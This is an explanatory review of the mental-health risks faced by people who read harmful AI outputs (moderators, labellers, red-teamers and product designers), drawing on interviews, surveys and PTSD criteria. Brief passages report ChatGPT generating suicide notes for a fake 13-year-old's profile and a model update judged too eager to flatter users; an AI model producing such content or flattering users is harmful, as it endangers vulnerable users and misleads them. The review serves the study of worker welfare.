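# Harm to designers and reviewers who read upsetting AI outputs, and how to protect them

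## Who reads harmful model outputs, and what harm to them means

Language models such as ChatGPT write text in reply to a user's request, and other generative models make images, audio or video. People review these outputs before a company releases a product that uses such a model, and often for as long as the product runs. They check whether each output answers the question, keeps the right tone and follows the company's rules. Some outputs are harmful, meaning that they are hateful, stereotyping, violent, sexual, abusive or otherwise likely to upset the reader. An output reviewer is anyone who reads model outputs as part of a job or a study, whatever their job title.

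The question of whether reading upsetting model outputs harms people, and what would protect them, is fairly new. Most of the relevant research began with content moderators, who judge what users post on social media. Researchers have studied designers much less, though designers also read model outputs while working out how a product should behave.

### The people who do the reading

Three of the jobs have settled names and are together called "content work". Content moderation means judging whether material that people post or generate on a platform breaks the platform's rules. Data labelling means sorting or rating text, images or model outputs for training or testing a model. Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful outputs in order to find its faults. The jobs can overlap. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers and found that 25 did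 more than one of these jobs. Four of the nine red-teamers did all three.

The best-known labellers are probably the outsourced workers in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Labelling has since spread to ordinary conversations. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' chats and rate the chatbot's replies, and Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too.

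*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks red-teaming into three steps. The tester takes on the persona of an adversary, such as a racist or a sex trafficker, invents a plan that this person might use against the system, then judges the output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactional labour, because the tester plays a part and produces the harmful material together with the model instead of only viewing it. Some red-teamers are company employees, while others work for vendors, take the job as crowdworkers, or volunteer. More than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, attacked the largest language models at the DEFCON hacker conference in 2023.

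Company staff also read chats that software has flagged, and unlike the other readers, they see the distress of real people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small trained team that reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone; the team can ban accounts and may refer a case to the police. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how trained reviewers help decide when to alert a friend or relative whom the user has nominated. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated from OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's then roughly 800 million weekly users were expressing suicidal intent to it each week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up, and a worker who felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

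Other people come across harmful outputs while doing a different job. Researchers run a fixed list of prompts (a test set) through a model and score each answer, and developers try out features. Designing a model's tone also requires reading its outputs. For example, Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts how OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave one update a "vibe check" before release and thought it too eager to flatter.

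The main evidence on designers comes from *Designing Responsible AI*, for which Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 user-experience (UX) practitioners and eight responsible-AI experts at one large technology company in the summer of 2022. Unlike the experts, who had chosen to look for harms, the UX practitioners were neither trained nor required to find them, yet they often saw outputs they considered toxic.

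The group has since widened. According to *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), people who build applications by writing prompts now include designers, writers and lawyers. In a small design study for the same project, none of the six participants without responsible-AI expertise said they usually considered potential harms when writing a prompt. People who aren't thinking about harm are unlikely to be prepared for an upsetting output.

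### How the terms of exposure differ

The most obvious difference between these groups is how much content they see. Most respondents to the *AURA* survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week on content, while the red-teamers spent a median of 15. There is no comparable figure for designers; Wang and colleagues did not count how many toxic outputs their interviewees read.

The amount of harmful output people read doesn't reliably indicate how much choice or warning they have. A red-teamer asks for harmful output and so expects it, though the details may still surprise. Volunteers can walk away, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red-team for their own company may not be in a position to refuse. A designer gets little warning, since the harmful reply appears during an ordinary task. In the interviews, UX practitioners described telling members of the public at the start of prototype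 tests that they might see something harmful. The interviews record no similar routine for the practitioners themselves, who in some sessions saw the output at the same moment as the tester.

Job security and access to care tend to go together. Employees typically have stable jobs, and some companies also offer them an assistance programme with mental health resources. Vendors' workers have fewer protections. Pendse and colleagues note that many moderators and red-teamers are not formal full-time employees of the companies they support, so they may lack the benefits that would pay for treatment. Even when a therapist is available, strict performance targets or fear of losing their job can keep workers from going. Gillespie and colleagues are rightly sceptical of event organisers who concluded that nobody needed the on-call therapists because nobody used them.

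A designer on a company's staff, with a salary and a health plan, is probably better off than most people who read harmful outputs. But the designer may not have been told that the health plan is meant to help with this kind of upset.

### Why a designer meets harmful outputs at all

Designers can't leave all the unpleasant reading to a safety team, because nobody can tell from a sketch of a product what the model will output. Muralikumar (2025), in *From Research to UX Practice*, interviewed 14 UX practitioners and found that they wanted a "sandbox" where they could work with the model directly and prototype with its real outputs. Older methods such as Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine, give limited help because the person will not make the machine's mistakes.

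Designers do what the interviewees in *Designing Responsible AI* called test-driving. They write a prompt, read the reply, change the prompt and read again. They try several versions of each prompt because small changes matter. One interviewee had found that a single space at the end of a prompt could change the whole output.

Designers run each version of a prompt more than once because a language model usually picks its next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can give a harmless answer one time and an ugly one the next. One content worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to pick out sexual terms from a list of 100. The worker ran it four times and wondered how to reconcile the results if they all differed.

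Designers have to read a model's outputs to find the harmful ones before users see them. Filters help, but the team first needs to know what to filter. One practitioner's main concern was what he could do before the output reached anyone outside the team.

An illustration shows how this adds up (the numbers are made up, and chosen for easy arithmetic). A designer has 40 prompts, writes 5 versions of each and takes 4 samples of every version:

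40 × 5 × 4 = 800 outputs

If 3% of them are harmful, the designer meets

800 × 0.03 = 24 harmful outputs.

Reading all 800 outputs at half a minute each would take a little under seven hours, or roughly one day. Each of the 40 prompts has 20 outputs. If harmful outputs fell at random, the chance of a given prompt having at least one would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, so the designer could not guess beforehand which prompts were safe to open. In practice, harmful outputs would tend to cluster around certain subjects. Their number also depends heavily on the rate, with 4 harmful outputs at 0.5% and 80 at 10%. The interviews with designers date from 2022, when models and their filters were cruder, so they are a poor guide to today's rate.

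### What the outputs contain

Twenty-four harmful outputs could differ greatly from one another. The most obvious kind is graphic or abusive material, which includes descriptions of violence, sexual content, slurs, threats and, at the extreme, descriptions of child sexual abuse. Readers recognise this material at once, and a list of banned words is more likely to catch it than any other kind.

Material about self-harm may upset a reader even if it contains no offensive words. Value the Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* reports that Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told an interviewer he started crying after reading three suicide notes. ChatGPT had generated them for the fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, and one was addressed to her parents. Ahmed knew the girl did not exist. His reaction shows that text about an invented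 person can upset a professional reader, though one case doesn't show how common such reactions are.

Stereotypes are the third kind, and the one that a designer of an everyday product seems most likely to meet. For example, a tool that drafts job references might call the men "decisive" and the women "supportive". Each reference may look neutral on its own, so a filter wouldn't flag it and a reader might not either. The pattern only shows when someone compares many outputs, so checking for it takes more reading. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies may rely unfairly on their own minority employees to spot bias, which would expose those employees to material that demeans them.

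"Toxic" output has no agreed definition, and Wang and colleagues mention a dispute over whether toxicity is a property of the words themselves or depends on who is using them and where. The second view seems more accurate when the concern is the reader's welfare, because the same sentence about immigrants may bore one reviewer and still be on another's mind that evening.

### What counts as harm

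"Harm" covers effects of very different weight, and only one of those below is a clinical diagnosis.

The mildest harm is passing upset, meaning disgust, anger, sadness or worry that comes from reading the outputs and fades by itself. This may be all that most readers experience.

Burnout is exhaustion, growing cynicism about the job and a sense of getting little done, caused by long-term stress at work. The World Health Organization classifies it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Upsetting material can contribute to burnout, but so can quotas and monotony, which makes it a poor measure of harm from the outputs themselves.

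Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms, such as intrusive memories and avoidance, that come from seeing or hearing about other people's trauma. Researchers have long studied it in therapists and emergency workers. It is not a separate diagnosis, but someone with severe symptoms may qualify for a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) under the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by more than a month of symptoms that include intrusive memories, avoidance, darker moods or beliefs and a constant state of alert. Repeated exposure to traumatic material through work can count, as Gillespie and colleagues note, and moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. But the criterion assumes that the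 event happened to someone, so it is unclear how it applies to a scene that a model made up. The biased job references would not meet it.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It is not a diagnosis, and the idea is better known in connection with soldiers and healthcare workers. It applies most directly to red-teamers, who help make the material, but a designer whose prompt gets a vile output might also feel a little of it.

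The last effect is lowered regard for one's own group. Women who keep reading demeaning claims about women, or Muslims who keep reading them about Muslims, come to think less of their own group. This is also not a diagnosis. A person could show it on a questionnaire while sleeping well and feeling no distress, so a survey of trauma symptoms would miss it.

### Evidence from people who see worse

Most of the evidence on these effects comes from people who see more and worse material than a designer does. Moderators often screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, according to the studies that Pendse and colleagues review. A designer who reads two dozen bad paragraphs in a day sees far less. Research on red-teamers is more relevant, but Gillespie and colleagues found little of it. The interviews with designers covered how they handle responsible-AI problems, not their health. They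 show that designers encounter toxic outputs and that some feel anxious about showing them to test users, but they cannot show whether anyone was harmed.

The rates of trauma symptoms among moderators therefore can't be applied directly to designers, and for graphic material they are very likely too high. They still aren't a safe upper limit, because designers may get less warning than moderators, no training for the material and no counsellor assigned to the team. Earlier work on limiting exposure, as Zhang and colleagues observe, also dealt mainly with images and video, while a chatbot designer mostly reads text. If repeatedly reading stereotypes does damage of its own, moderators' trauma scores are a poor measure of it.

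## Why reading or eliciting such outputs might do harm

How far the research on moderators applies to designers depends on what causes the harm. If the cause is graphic detail, designers should be much safer than moderators, because they see so little of it. But a few paragraphs might be enough to harm them if the cause is having prompted the material or belonging to the group it insults. Researchers have proposed four explanations: repeated exposure to traumatic detail, taking an active part in making the material, playing a hateful character, and reading attacks on one's own group. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from people in other jobs.

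### Repeated exposure to traumatic detail

The most detailed account is *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024). It covers police analysts and content moderators, who rarely meet victims but spend their days with statements, photographs and recordings of terrible events. Woodhams herself came across the details of hundreds of sexual offences in 18 months as a crime analyst.

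Their model builds on a theory of PTSD that Anke Ehlers and David Clark published in 2000. According to this theory, people stay ill because a past event still feels like a present threat. This can happen because they draw conclusions such as that nowhere is safe. It can also happen because the memory is full of sights and sounds but only loosely tied to a time and place, so a small reminder brings it back.

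Woodhams and Duran apply this to analysts. Each case leaves a memory, so a heavy caseload leaves many memories and many possible reminders. The analyst wasn't there, which makes the event harder to place in the past. The memory of an assault in a nightclub may then come back on a night out. The variety of cases also suggests to the analyst that such things can happen anywhere and to anyone. Some ways of coping, such as avoiding nightclubs or brooding over the case, can keep the symptoms going.

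Analysts' own descriptions fit the model. Some lock their windows and walk with their keys in hand, and some have come to see all men as potential predators. Figures are harder to find. A quarter of an American task force on internet crimes against children reported high levels of secondary traumatic stress, but that job can also involve meeting victims or offenders. The one comparison that Woodhams and Duran found between direct and indirect work suggests that distance helps. Forensic scientists in laboratories reported less secondary traumatic stress than those in the field, though still a moderate amount.

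Woodhams and Duran expect video with sound to be riskier than pictures or text alone, because it gives viewers more to remember. Most laboratory experiments use film. Healthy volunteers watch scenes such as the aftermath of real car crashes, then keep a diary of the moments they remember without meaning to. According to *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, 458 volunteers in 16 studies averaged five or six of these intrusive memories in the following week.

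Words alone can have this effect. In *Can Listening to a Verbal Trauma Report Induce Intrusions?*, Daniels, Thielemann and Borg (2024) played 61 volunteers a spoken report of just under 12 minutes about the aftermath of road accidents. The volunteers' mood worsened, their anxiety rose, and they recorded intrusive memories over the next week. The designer in the earlier illustration would spend about as long reading 24 harmful outputs for half a minute each.

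But the volunteers had first practised forming mental images, and they listened with their eyes closed while picturing each scene. A designer reads to judge whether a reply is good, and can skim. Daniels and colleagues had no group that listened to a dull report, so they couldn't tell how many of the memories came from the content and how many from asking people to look out for them.

For AI outputs, the least certain step is the one from reading to feeling unsafe. A red-teamer who reads 300 generated assaults mainly learns about a model, unlike an analyst who learns about real events from 300 victims' statements. Intrusive images may not depend on that step, since people can picture a scene without believing it. However, the recording was presented to the volunteers as a journalist's notes, not as something a machine had made up.

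### Taking part in making the material

Gillespie and colleagues argue that red-teaming differs from moderation because the tester has to break moral rules on purpose. One red-teamer they quote suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Moderators remove hateful material, whereas red-teamers succeed by eliciting more and worse material.

Pendse and colleagues built their concept of interactional labour on this difference. Testers may know that the work protects people and still feel that a decent person would not be good at it. Pendse and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologist E. Tory Higgins that traces guilt, shame and anxiety to such gaps between how people see themselves and how they think they ought to be. Moral injury is the more serious version, in which the guilt or shame lasts.

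Their first evidence that committing violence harms people more than seeing it comes from soldiers. In several studies, American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after the researchers allowed for how much violence each had been exposed to. This comparison is useful because it helps separate the effect of killing from the effect of seeing violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD and higher rates of depression and anxiety, but that evidence is harder to interpret because their work is often dangerous and badly paid.

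People and animals really die in these jobs, while a red-teamer types sentences to what they know is a program. Pendse and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply by citing a virtual-reality version of a famous obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. This makes it plausible that a red-teamer feels tense or guilty during a session. But the findings on veterans were worrying because the effects lasted, and the experiment doesn't show that the stress does. The comparison with soldiers is therefore weak evidence that red-teaming causes lasting illness, and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

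The case for moral injury may be stronger when the victims are real rather than pretend, because the definition also covers failing to prevent a wrong. A red-teamer who misses a fault, or a designer who sees a worrying reply and lets the product go out anyway, may later learn that the product hurt a user. Guilt over that would be much closer to what doctors and soldiers describe, and it could affect people who never tried to provoke a model.

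Moral injury has recently gained some official recognition. Harvard University, whose researchers worked on the change, reports that the American Psychiatric Association added the word "Moral" to the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" in a September 2025 update to its diagnostic manual. The category is on a list of conditions that may need a clinician's attention, but moral injury still isn't a mental disorder. The change has no bearing on whether red-teaming causes moral injury.

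### Playing a hateful character

Besides moral injury, which comes from what people think they have done, Pendse and colleagues worry that testers may blur the line between themselves and the part they play. To attack a model as a white supremacist would, a red-teamer may need to study how white supremacists talk, learn their coded language and argue from their point of view for hours. Some of those thoughts might stay with the tester afterwards. The tester could start to mistake them for their own, or wonder why they came so easily.

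The comparison here is with actors. Some who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in daily life. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or took on parts of the characters' identities, and a few re-enacted their roles during a psychosis. Gillespie and colleagues make a related comparison with undercover police officers, who regularly break rules for a good cause and sometimes suffer a "loss of self".

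As Pendse and colleagues describe them, these are mostly reports of individual cases, so they show that a role can stay with someone, but not how many actors play murderers for years without being harmed. An actor also uses voice and body, often in the same role night after night, while a red-teamer may go through several characters in an afternoon. The actors who played patients came to resemble people who were suffering, but it doesn't follow that playing a racist makes anyone more racist or more ashamed.

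Some moderators have come to hold the fringe views in the posts they review. Pendse and colleagues count this as the same phenomenon, but it looks like a different one because those moderators were not playing a role. Their cases suggest instead that repeated reading can persuade people, which would be a concern for everyone who reviews outputs.

Knowing that it is pretend may not fully protect the tester either. In the randomised trial *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, people watched a filmed interview with a man who had done something seriously wrong. Those who believed it was fiction were more willing to identify and sympathise with him, though they did not necessarily approve of what he had done. A fictional frame may therefore make it easier to get into the role of a hateful character. But participants only watched one film, and the trial didn't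 test whether anyone had trouble leaving the character behind.

### What carries over to a designer

Most of the argument that distinguishes red-teaming from moderation doesn't apply to a designer who asks for a recipe and gets a slur. The designer didn't set out to do anything wrong, didn't play a villain and isn't rewarded for getting a worse reply. They have little to feel guilty about, although after a morning spent rewording a prompt they might still wonder what they did to cause the slur.

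Designers play characters when they write prompts as a typical user would. Gillespie and colleagues note that red-teamers also sometimes pose as a harmless user, such as a person with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. The designer of a fitness app might well write the same prompt. Playing this user resembles the work of the actors who played patients more than playing a terrorist does, and it could be hard on a designer who has had an eating disorder.

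Designers are at a particular disadvantage because upsetting outputs can take them by surprise. According to Ehlers and Clark's theory, people who expect an event are more likely to remember it as a story with a context and less likely to store it as disconnected sights and sounds, so the memory should come back to them less often. In some police units, one analyst reads a case before passing it to a colleague for detailed work and so can warn the colleague about it, and analysts value this preparation. Designers are exposed to less upsetting material than reviewers, but nobody knows how the benefit of lower exposure compares with the benefit of a warning.

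### Reading attacks on one's own group

Two psychological theories suggest why an output that demeans a group might hurt a reader who belongs to it.

Ilan Meyer's theory of minority stress, set out in 2003 for lesbian, gay and bisexual people, holds that stigma adds to the ordinary strains of life and, over time, damages people's mental health. Some of the added strain comes from events such as insults or losing a job. The rest comes from expecting rejection, hiding who they are, or coming to believe what others say about them. A gay reviewer who labels homophobic text all day would face the same insults at work that already cause strain outside it, and might come to believe some of them.

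Stereotype threat, the worry that one will confirm a bad stereotype about one's group, is a poor basis for predicting harm to reviewers. In the standard example, a woman who is reminded before a mathematics test that women are supposedly bad at mathematics is distracted by that worry and does worse. A reviewer who reads the same claim in an output might likewise find it harder to concentrate on the next output. But the theory is about performance in the moment, not lasting illness, and several large replications have failed to find the effect.

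Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) apply minority stress to this work in *Queering the Audits*. They ran a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS, an AI conference, in 2025, where 16 queer attendees worked in four groups, each on a different imagined AI system. One group of four spent half an hour on a case about workers who label toxic and hateful text. The group argued that queer labellers routinely face concentrated hatred of people like themselves, and that individually minor remarks can together lead to anxiety, depression and PTSD. They also pointed out that a queer worker in a country hostile to queer people may get no support, because explaining what is upsetting about the job would reveal that they are queer and could put them in danger.

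This last point is the most useful, because it identifies a harm that a general count of upsetting outputs would miss. However, the workshop is very weak evidence that the harm occurs. Pranav and colleagues did not measure any labellers' health, and the group had already read in the written scenario that the workers were exposed to psychological harm. The participants were AI specialists drawing on their own experience and earlier research, not labellers describing their jobs.

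Of the four explanations, minority stress seems the most relevant to designers. It requires only the sort of stereotype that an everyday product might produce, without gore, bad intentions or a long shift. The main difficulty with this explanation is that minority stress comes from the way people treat one another, while a language model has no contempt for anyone, as designers know better than most readers.

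### What changes when a machine wrote it

Knowing that a machine wrote an output may not make it much less upsetting to read. Some research finds weaker emotional reactions when people know that something is made up, but the difference isn't always large. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* compared real social rejections with rejections that people acted out in improvised scenes, and found fairly similar bodily responses. People whose heart rate and muscle activity reacted more to one tended to react more to the other.

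AI-generated images can arouse emotion as effectively as human-made ones. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* describes 847 images generated to arouse 12 emotions, including disgust and anger, and tested in studies with 2,470 people from 58 countries. Adam Mickiewicz University reports that, on average, the images worked at least as well as the standard sets psychologists use. However, the researchers refined these images to arouse emotion, and nobody refines a chatbot's unplanned replies that way. Text may also affect people differently, because clumsy wording reminds readers that nobody meant it.

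Reviewers can never get through all the material a model can generate. A red-teamer who finds one way to get a bomb recipe knows that there are others, and lacks the definite result that a moderator gets from removing a video. Pendse and colleagues think this can make the work feel pointless, and they compare the feeling to the compassion fatigue of therapists and social workers who repeatedly see the same kinds of distress. A designer who keeps revising prompts may see few harmful outputs, but also never reaches the end of them.

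Responsibility for an upsetting AI output is harder to place than responsibility for a social media post, which has an author the reader can blame. The reader of an AI output typed the request and perhaps also designed the product, so they may be the nearest person to hold responsible. Red-teamers have good reason to feel responsible, because they were trying to get exactly that output. A designer might feel responsible too, but could equally blame the company that trained the model.

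A model's tone may also matter. If a stranger online writes that immigrants are lazy, the reader can put it down to one unpleasant person. A model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and tends to sound calm and confident, so the same claim might read as a summary of what everyone thinks. For an immigrant reader, this could be worse than a stranger's insult. This is only a conjecture, and it may not apply well to designers, because someone who has seen a model contradict itself on two runs of the same prompt is unlikely to take either answer as what society thinks.

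### Whether invented events can count towards PTSD

Whether there is a real victim matters most for the diagnosis of PTSD. *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014), published by SAMHSA, the US government's agency for mental health and addiction, lists the four kinds of exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence that meet the first criterion. A person can go through the event, witness it in person, learn that it happened to a close relative or friend, or have "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of the traumatic event(s)". The examples of this last kind are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly hear the details of child abuse.

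A note to this last route excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures, "unless this exposure is work related". A video of a killing can therefore count for a moderator who has to review it, but not for someone who comes across it at home. Pai, Suris and North (2017), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, explain that looser wording had led some researchers to treat watching the news after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as exposure to trauma. One estimate put "probable PTSD" from the attacks at 4% of the American population, or 11 million people. The revised edition of the manual keeps the exception for work (Epocrates, *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, 2024).

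The exception for work removes one obstacle for output reviewers, since it no longer matters that they read on a screen. The wording doesn't rule out text either, because the details are what count. But Pai and colleagues stress that the criterion requires both a traumatic event and the right kind of exposure to it. The exception relaxes only the rule on exposure, so, as the medical news site MDedge points out, an experience can't meet the criterion if no trauma has occurred, however distressing it is.

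Read literally, the criterion excludes a murder that a model made up, however vivid it is and however often a reviewer reads about it. Staff who read users' accounts of actual abuse could meet the criterion because the events were real, and so could a red-teamer whose model repeats the details of a real crime from its training data. A fake sexual image is harder to classify when it shows a real person in an invented act. The committee wrote the criterion before these cases were a practical question, and a clinician might reasonably read it more generously.

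As well as exposure, a diagnosis requires symptoms that cause serious distress or interfere with daily life. Most people who are upset by an afternoon with a chatbot will fall far short of this threshold.

But people can have symptoms of PTSD without experiencing an event that meets the diagnostic rule. *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* describes signs of PTSD in members of the public who had seen a disaster only in the news, and who therefore couldn't receive the diagnosis. Those disasters were real, so this doesn't establish what effects invented ones can have. A reviewer who has nightmares for weeks about a scene that never happened would similarly be ill enough to need treatment but unable to receive the diagnosis that workers' lawsuits have relied on. A clinician could still consider adjustment disorder, which is in the same chapter of the manual and doesn't require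 a traumatic event.

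## Surveys and clinical reports on content moderators

Moderators mostly review material about real events, so their work can expose them to trauma in the sense that a PTSD diagnosis requires. But the best-known surveys of their health use short symptom questionnaires, which don't provide a diagnosis. The surveys count how many moderators reach a cut-off score that usually separates patients from other people.

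### An open survey of moderators

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) report one of the first large surveys of moderators in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They looked for moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the link on to colleagues. The survey was anonymous, and 213 people began it. About half were women, and most lived in Europe. On average, they were 34 years old and had been moderating for just over four years.

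The main questionnaire was the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week. Each answer scores 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 40. A total of 10 or less is in the non-clinical range, 13 or more is associated with clinical depression, and 25 or more means severe distress. The survey also included a seven-question wellbeing scale that runs from 7 to 35, where 19.5 or less counts as low. The researchers wrote another 17 questions on secondary trauma. These have no cut-off, so the survey can't measure what share of moderators had secondary trauma.

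Of the 188 people who completed the CORE-10, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, 47.6% scored 13 or more, and 53.0% scored above the cutoff between clinical and non-clinical groups. Of those who completed the wellbeing scale, 27.4% had low wellbeing, compared with about 15% of the general population.

These figures are high, but nobody knows how many moderators saw the link and ignored it. People whose job had upset them may have been more willing to answer.

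### The repeat at one company

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, dealt with much of this problem by surveying a single company, which moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its approximately 200 moderators, 160 took part. They were younger than those in the open survey and had spent less time in the job. Most were men, and most lived in Asia.

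Moderate-to-severe distress was less common, at 24.4%, and 33.8% scored 13 or more. Low wellbeing was about as common as before, at 28.8%. The high response rate limits how much self-selection could have distorted these results. The true rate of moderate-to-severe distress would be about 20% if none of the roughly 40 missing moderators had it, and about 40% if all of them did. However, the company sent out the survey link, which may have made some people careful about what they admitted.

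Of the moderators, 76.9% reported seeing hate speech, 35.6% humiliation and 34.4% child sexual abuse material. Some saw distressing material daily (28.7%), weekly (21.3%) or monthly (5.6%), while the remaining 44.4% saw it less often or never. Half of the 89 who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

How bad the scores look depends on the comparison group. The company's moderators averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10. Spence and DeMarco cite a general-population average of 4.7, but *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 9.9, close to the moderators' average. The lower figure is more believable, because a cut-off of 11 would not separate patients from everyone else well if the average person scored 9.9. Students may be a fairer comparison for a young workforce, and Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate-to-severe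 distress.

### Daily exposure and distress

In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day had more symptoms than those who rarely saw it. Researchers call this pattern a dose-response relation. The table shows how many points higher the daily group scored, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of differences compatible with the data) in brackets.

| Comparison | Distress (CORE-10) | Secondary trauma |
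|---|---|---|
| Open survey: daily or less than monthly | 3.35 (0.60 to 6.10) | 6.26 (0.69 to 11.82) |
| The same, allowing for colleagues, feedback and breaks | 1.07 (−1.41 to 3.55) | 1.74 (−3.28 to 6.76) |
| Company survey: daily or weekly/monthly | 4.49 (0.59 to 8.38) | 8.68 (2.49 to 14.87) |
| Company survey: daily or less often | 4.68 (1.09 to 8.27) | 8.90 (3.19 to 14.60) |

One way to judge the size of a difference is to divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. By convention, a result of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The differences between daily and rare exposure at the company are about 0.65 for distress and 0.74 for secondary trauma. But the intervals are wide, and the real difference in distress could be as little as one point on the scale.

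The two results are also not fully independent. The secondary trauma questions include "I often feel sad", and scores on the two scales were strongly correlated at the company (0.77).

At the company, nearly all of the difference in symptoms was between moderators with daily exposure and everyone else. Those with weekly or monthly exposure scored only about 0.2 points higher on either scale than those with less. This isn't the steady rise with exposure that "dose-response" suggests. The open survey looks more like a gradual rise, but its middle group didn't differ significantly from the group with the least exposure.

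Neither survey found a significant link between exposure and wellbeing. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the wellbeing scale is too general to detect strain from a particular job, and that some moderators cope in ways that protect them. The scale also measures positive feelings, which a person may still have despite bad dreams about work.

The second row of the table fits least well with a simple link between exposure and distress. Spence and colleagues also asked moderators whether they talked to colleagues about distressing material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. After the analysis adjusted for these answers, the differences in that row shrank by more than two-thirds and were no longer significant. The three answers explained a further 23% of the variation in distress, whereas frequency of exposure had added less than 3%.

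Spence and colleagues conclude that good working conditions soften the effect of exposure. They may be right, but to show this they would need to test whether daily exposure is less strongly linked to distress among well-supported moderators than among others, and their published analysis doesn't include this test. Badly run workplaces might simply give people both more distressing material and less support. Daily exposure might also make people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks. If so, adjusting for survey answers about colleagues and breaks would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

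### What a one-time survey can show

In both surveys, each person answered questions only once. Exposure and distress were correlated, as we would expect if the material did harm, but several other factors could produce the same correlation or hide a real effect.

Self-selection could create a link between exposure and distress if distressed moderators who see terrible things every day were especially eager to take part. It could also hide a link, because avoiding reminders is a symptom of trauma and a survey about the job is a reminder. Dropout could bias the results in either direction too. In the open survey, 25 people left before completing the CORE-10 and 46 before the end, and their level of distress is unknown.

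Moderators' distress could also affect how much upsetting material they see or report seeing. Spence and colleagues asked moderators how often they encountered "something the average person might find upsetting". Someone who is already anxious or depressed may notice and remember more of such material, while a colleague in the same queue who is used to it might answer "less than monthly". If managers move struggling staff to easier queues, that could hide a real effect of exposure on distress.

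The biggest problem with surveys of current moderators may be that they miss people who have left the job. In a made-up example, 100 moderators see distressing material daily and 100 rarely do, and 40 of the first group and 20 of the second become badly distressed. If half of those 40 resign and nobody else does, a survey of current staff will find 20 distressed people among the 80 left in the first group, or 25%, against 20% in the second. The survey would show a gap of 5 percentage points, when the real gap was 20.

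### Moderators who have left

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries, 83 of whom no longer did the work. Most had worked for contractors of Meta or TikTok. Among TikTok's moderators, the 34 former ones averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10, a measure of psychological distress, compared with 17.2 for the 44 current ones. This difference fits the concern that surveys of current staff miss some of the harm.

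But leaving could make people worse off. Across the whole sample, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. The survey can't show whether unemployment made people distressed or distress kept them from finding work.

More frequent exposure was again associated with more distress. Distress scores were 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-step exposure scale, from rarely to several times a day, after the researchers controlled for time in the job, employment and use of medication or drugs. As in the earlier surveys, exposure had no clear link with wellbeing.

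The African moderators were far more distressed overall. They averaged 21.9 points, about twice the average at Spence and DeMarco's company, and 55% scored 20 or more, which put them in the top two bands of the scale. Spence and DeMarco's figure of 24.4% also includes the moderate band, which starts at 15, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

The gap cannot be attributed to the content alone. In interviews, 15 of these moderators also described expired work permits, low pay and counsellors who passed on what they heard. Participants were recruited through moderators' own online groups, with help from unions, so people with grievances may have been more likely to take part. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to give a single rate of distress for moderators.

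### When clinicians ask the questions

Questionnaires can overstate how many people are ill. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-funded study, used both questionnaires and clinical interviews.

The 166 moderators surveyed worked for contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. Of these, 25.9% reached the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% reached the cut-off for probable depression. They reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of work in the past two weeks, a weekly rate close to that of laboratory volunteers who have watched a single trauma film. How upsetting the worst memory was predicted PTSD symptoms, but the number of memories did not once other aspects of the job were taken into account.

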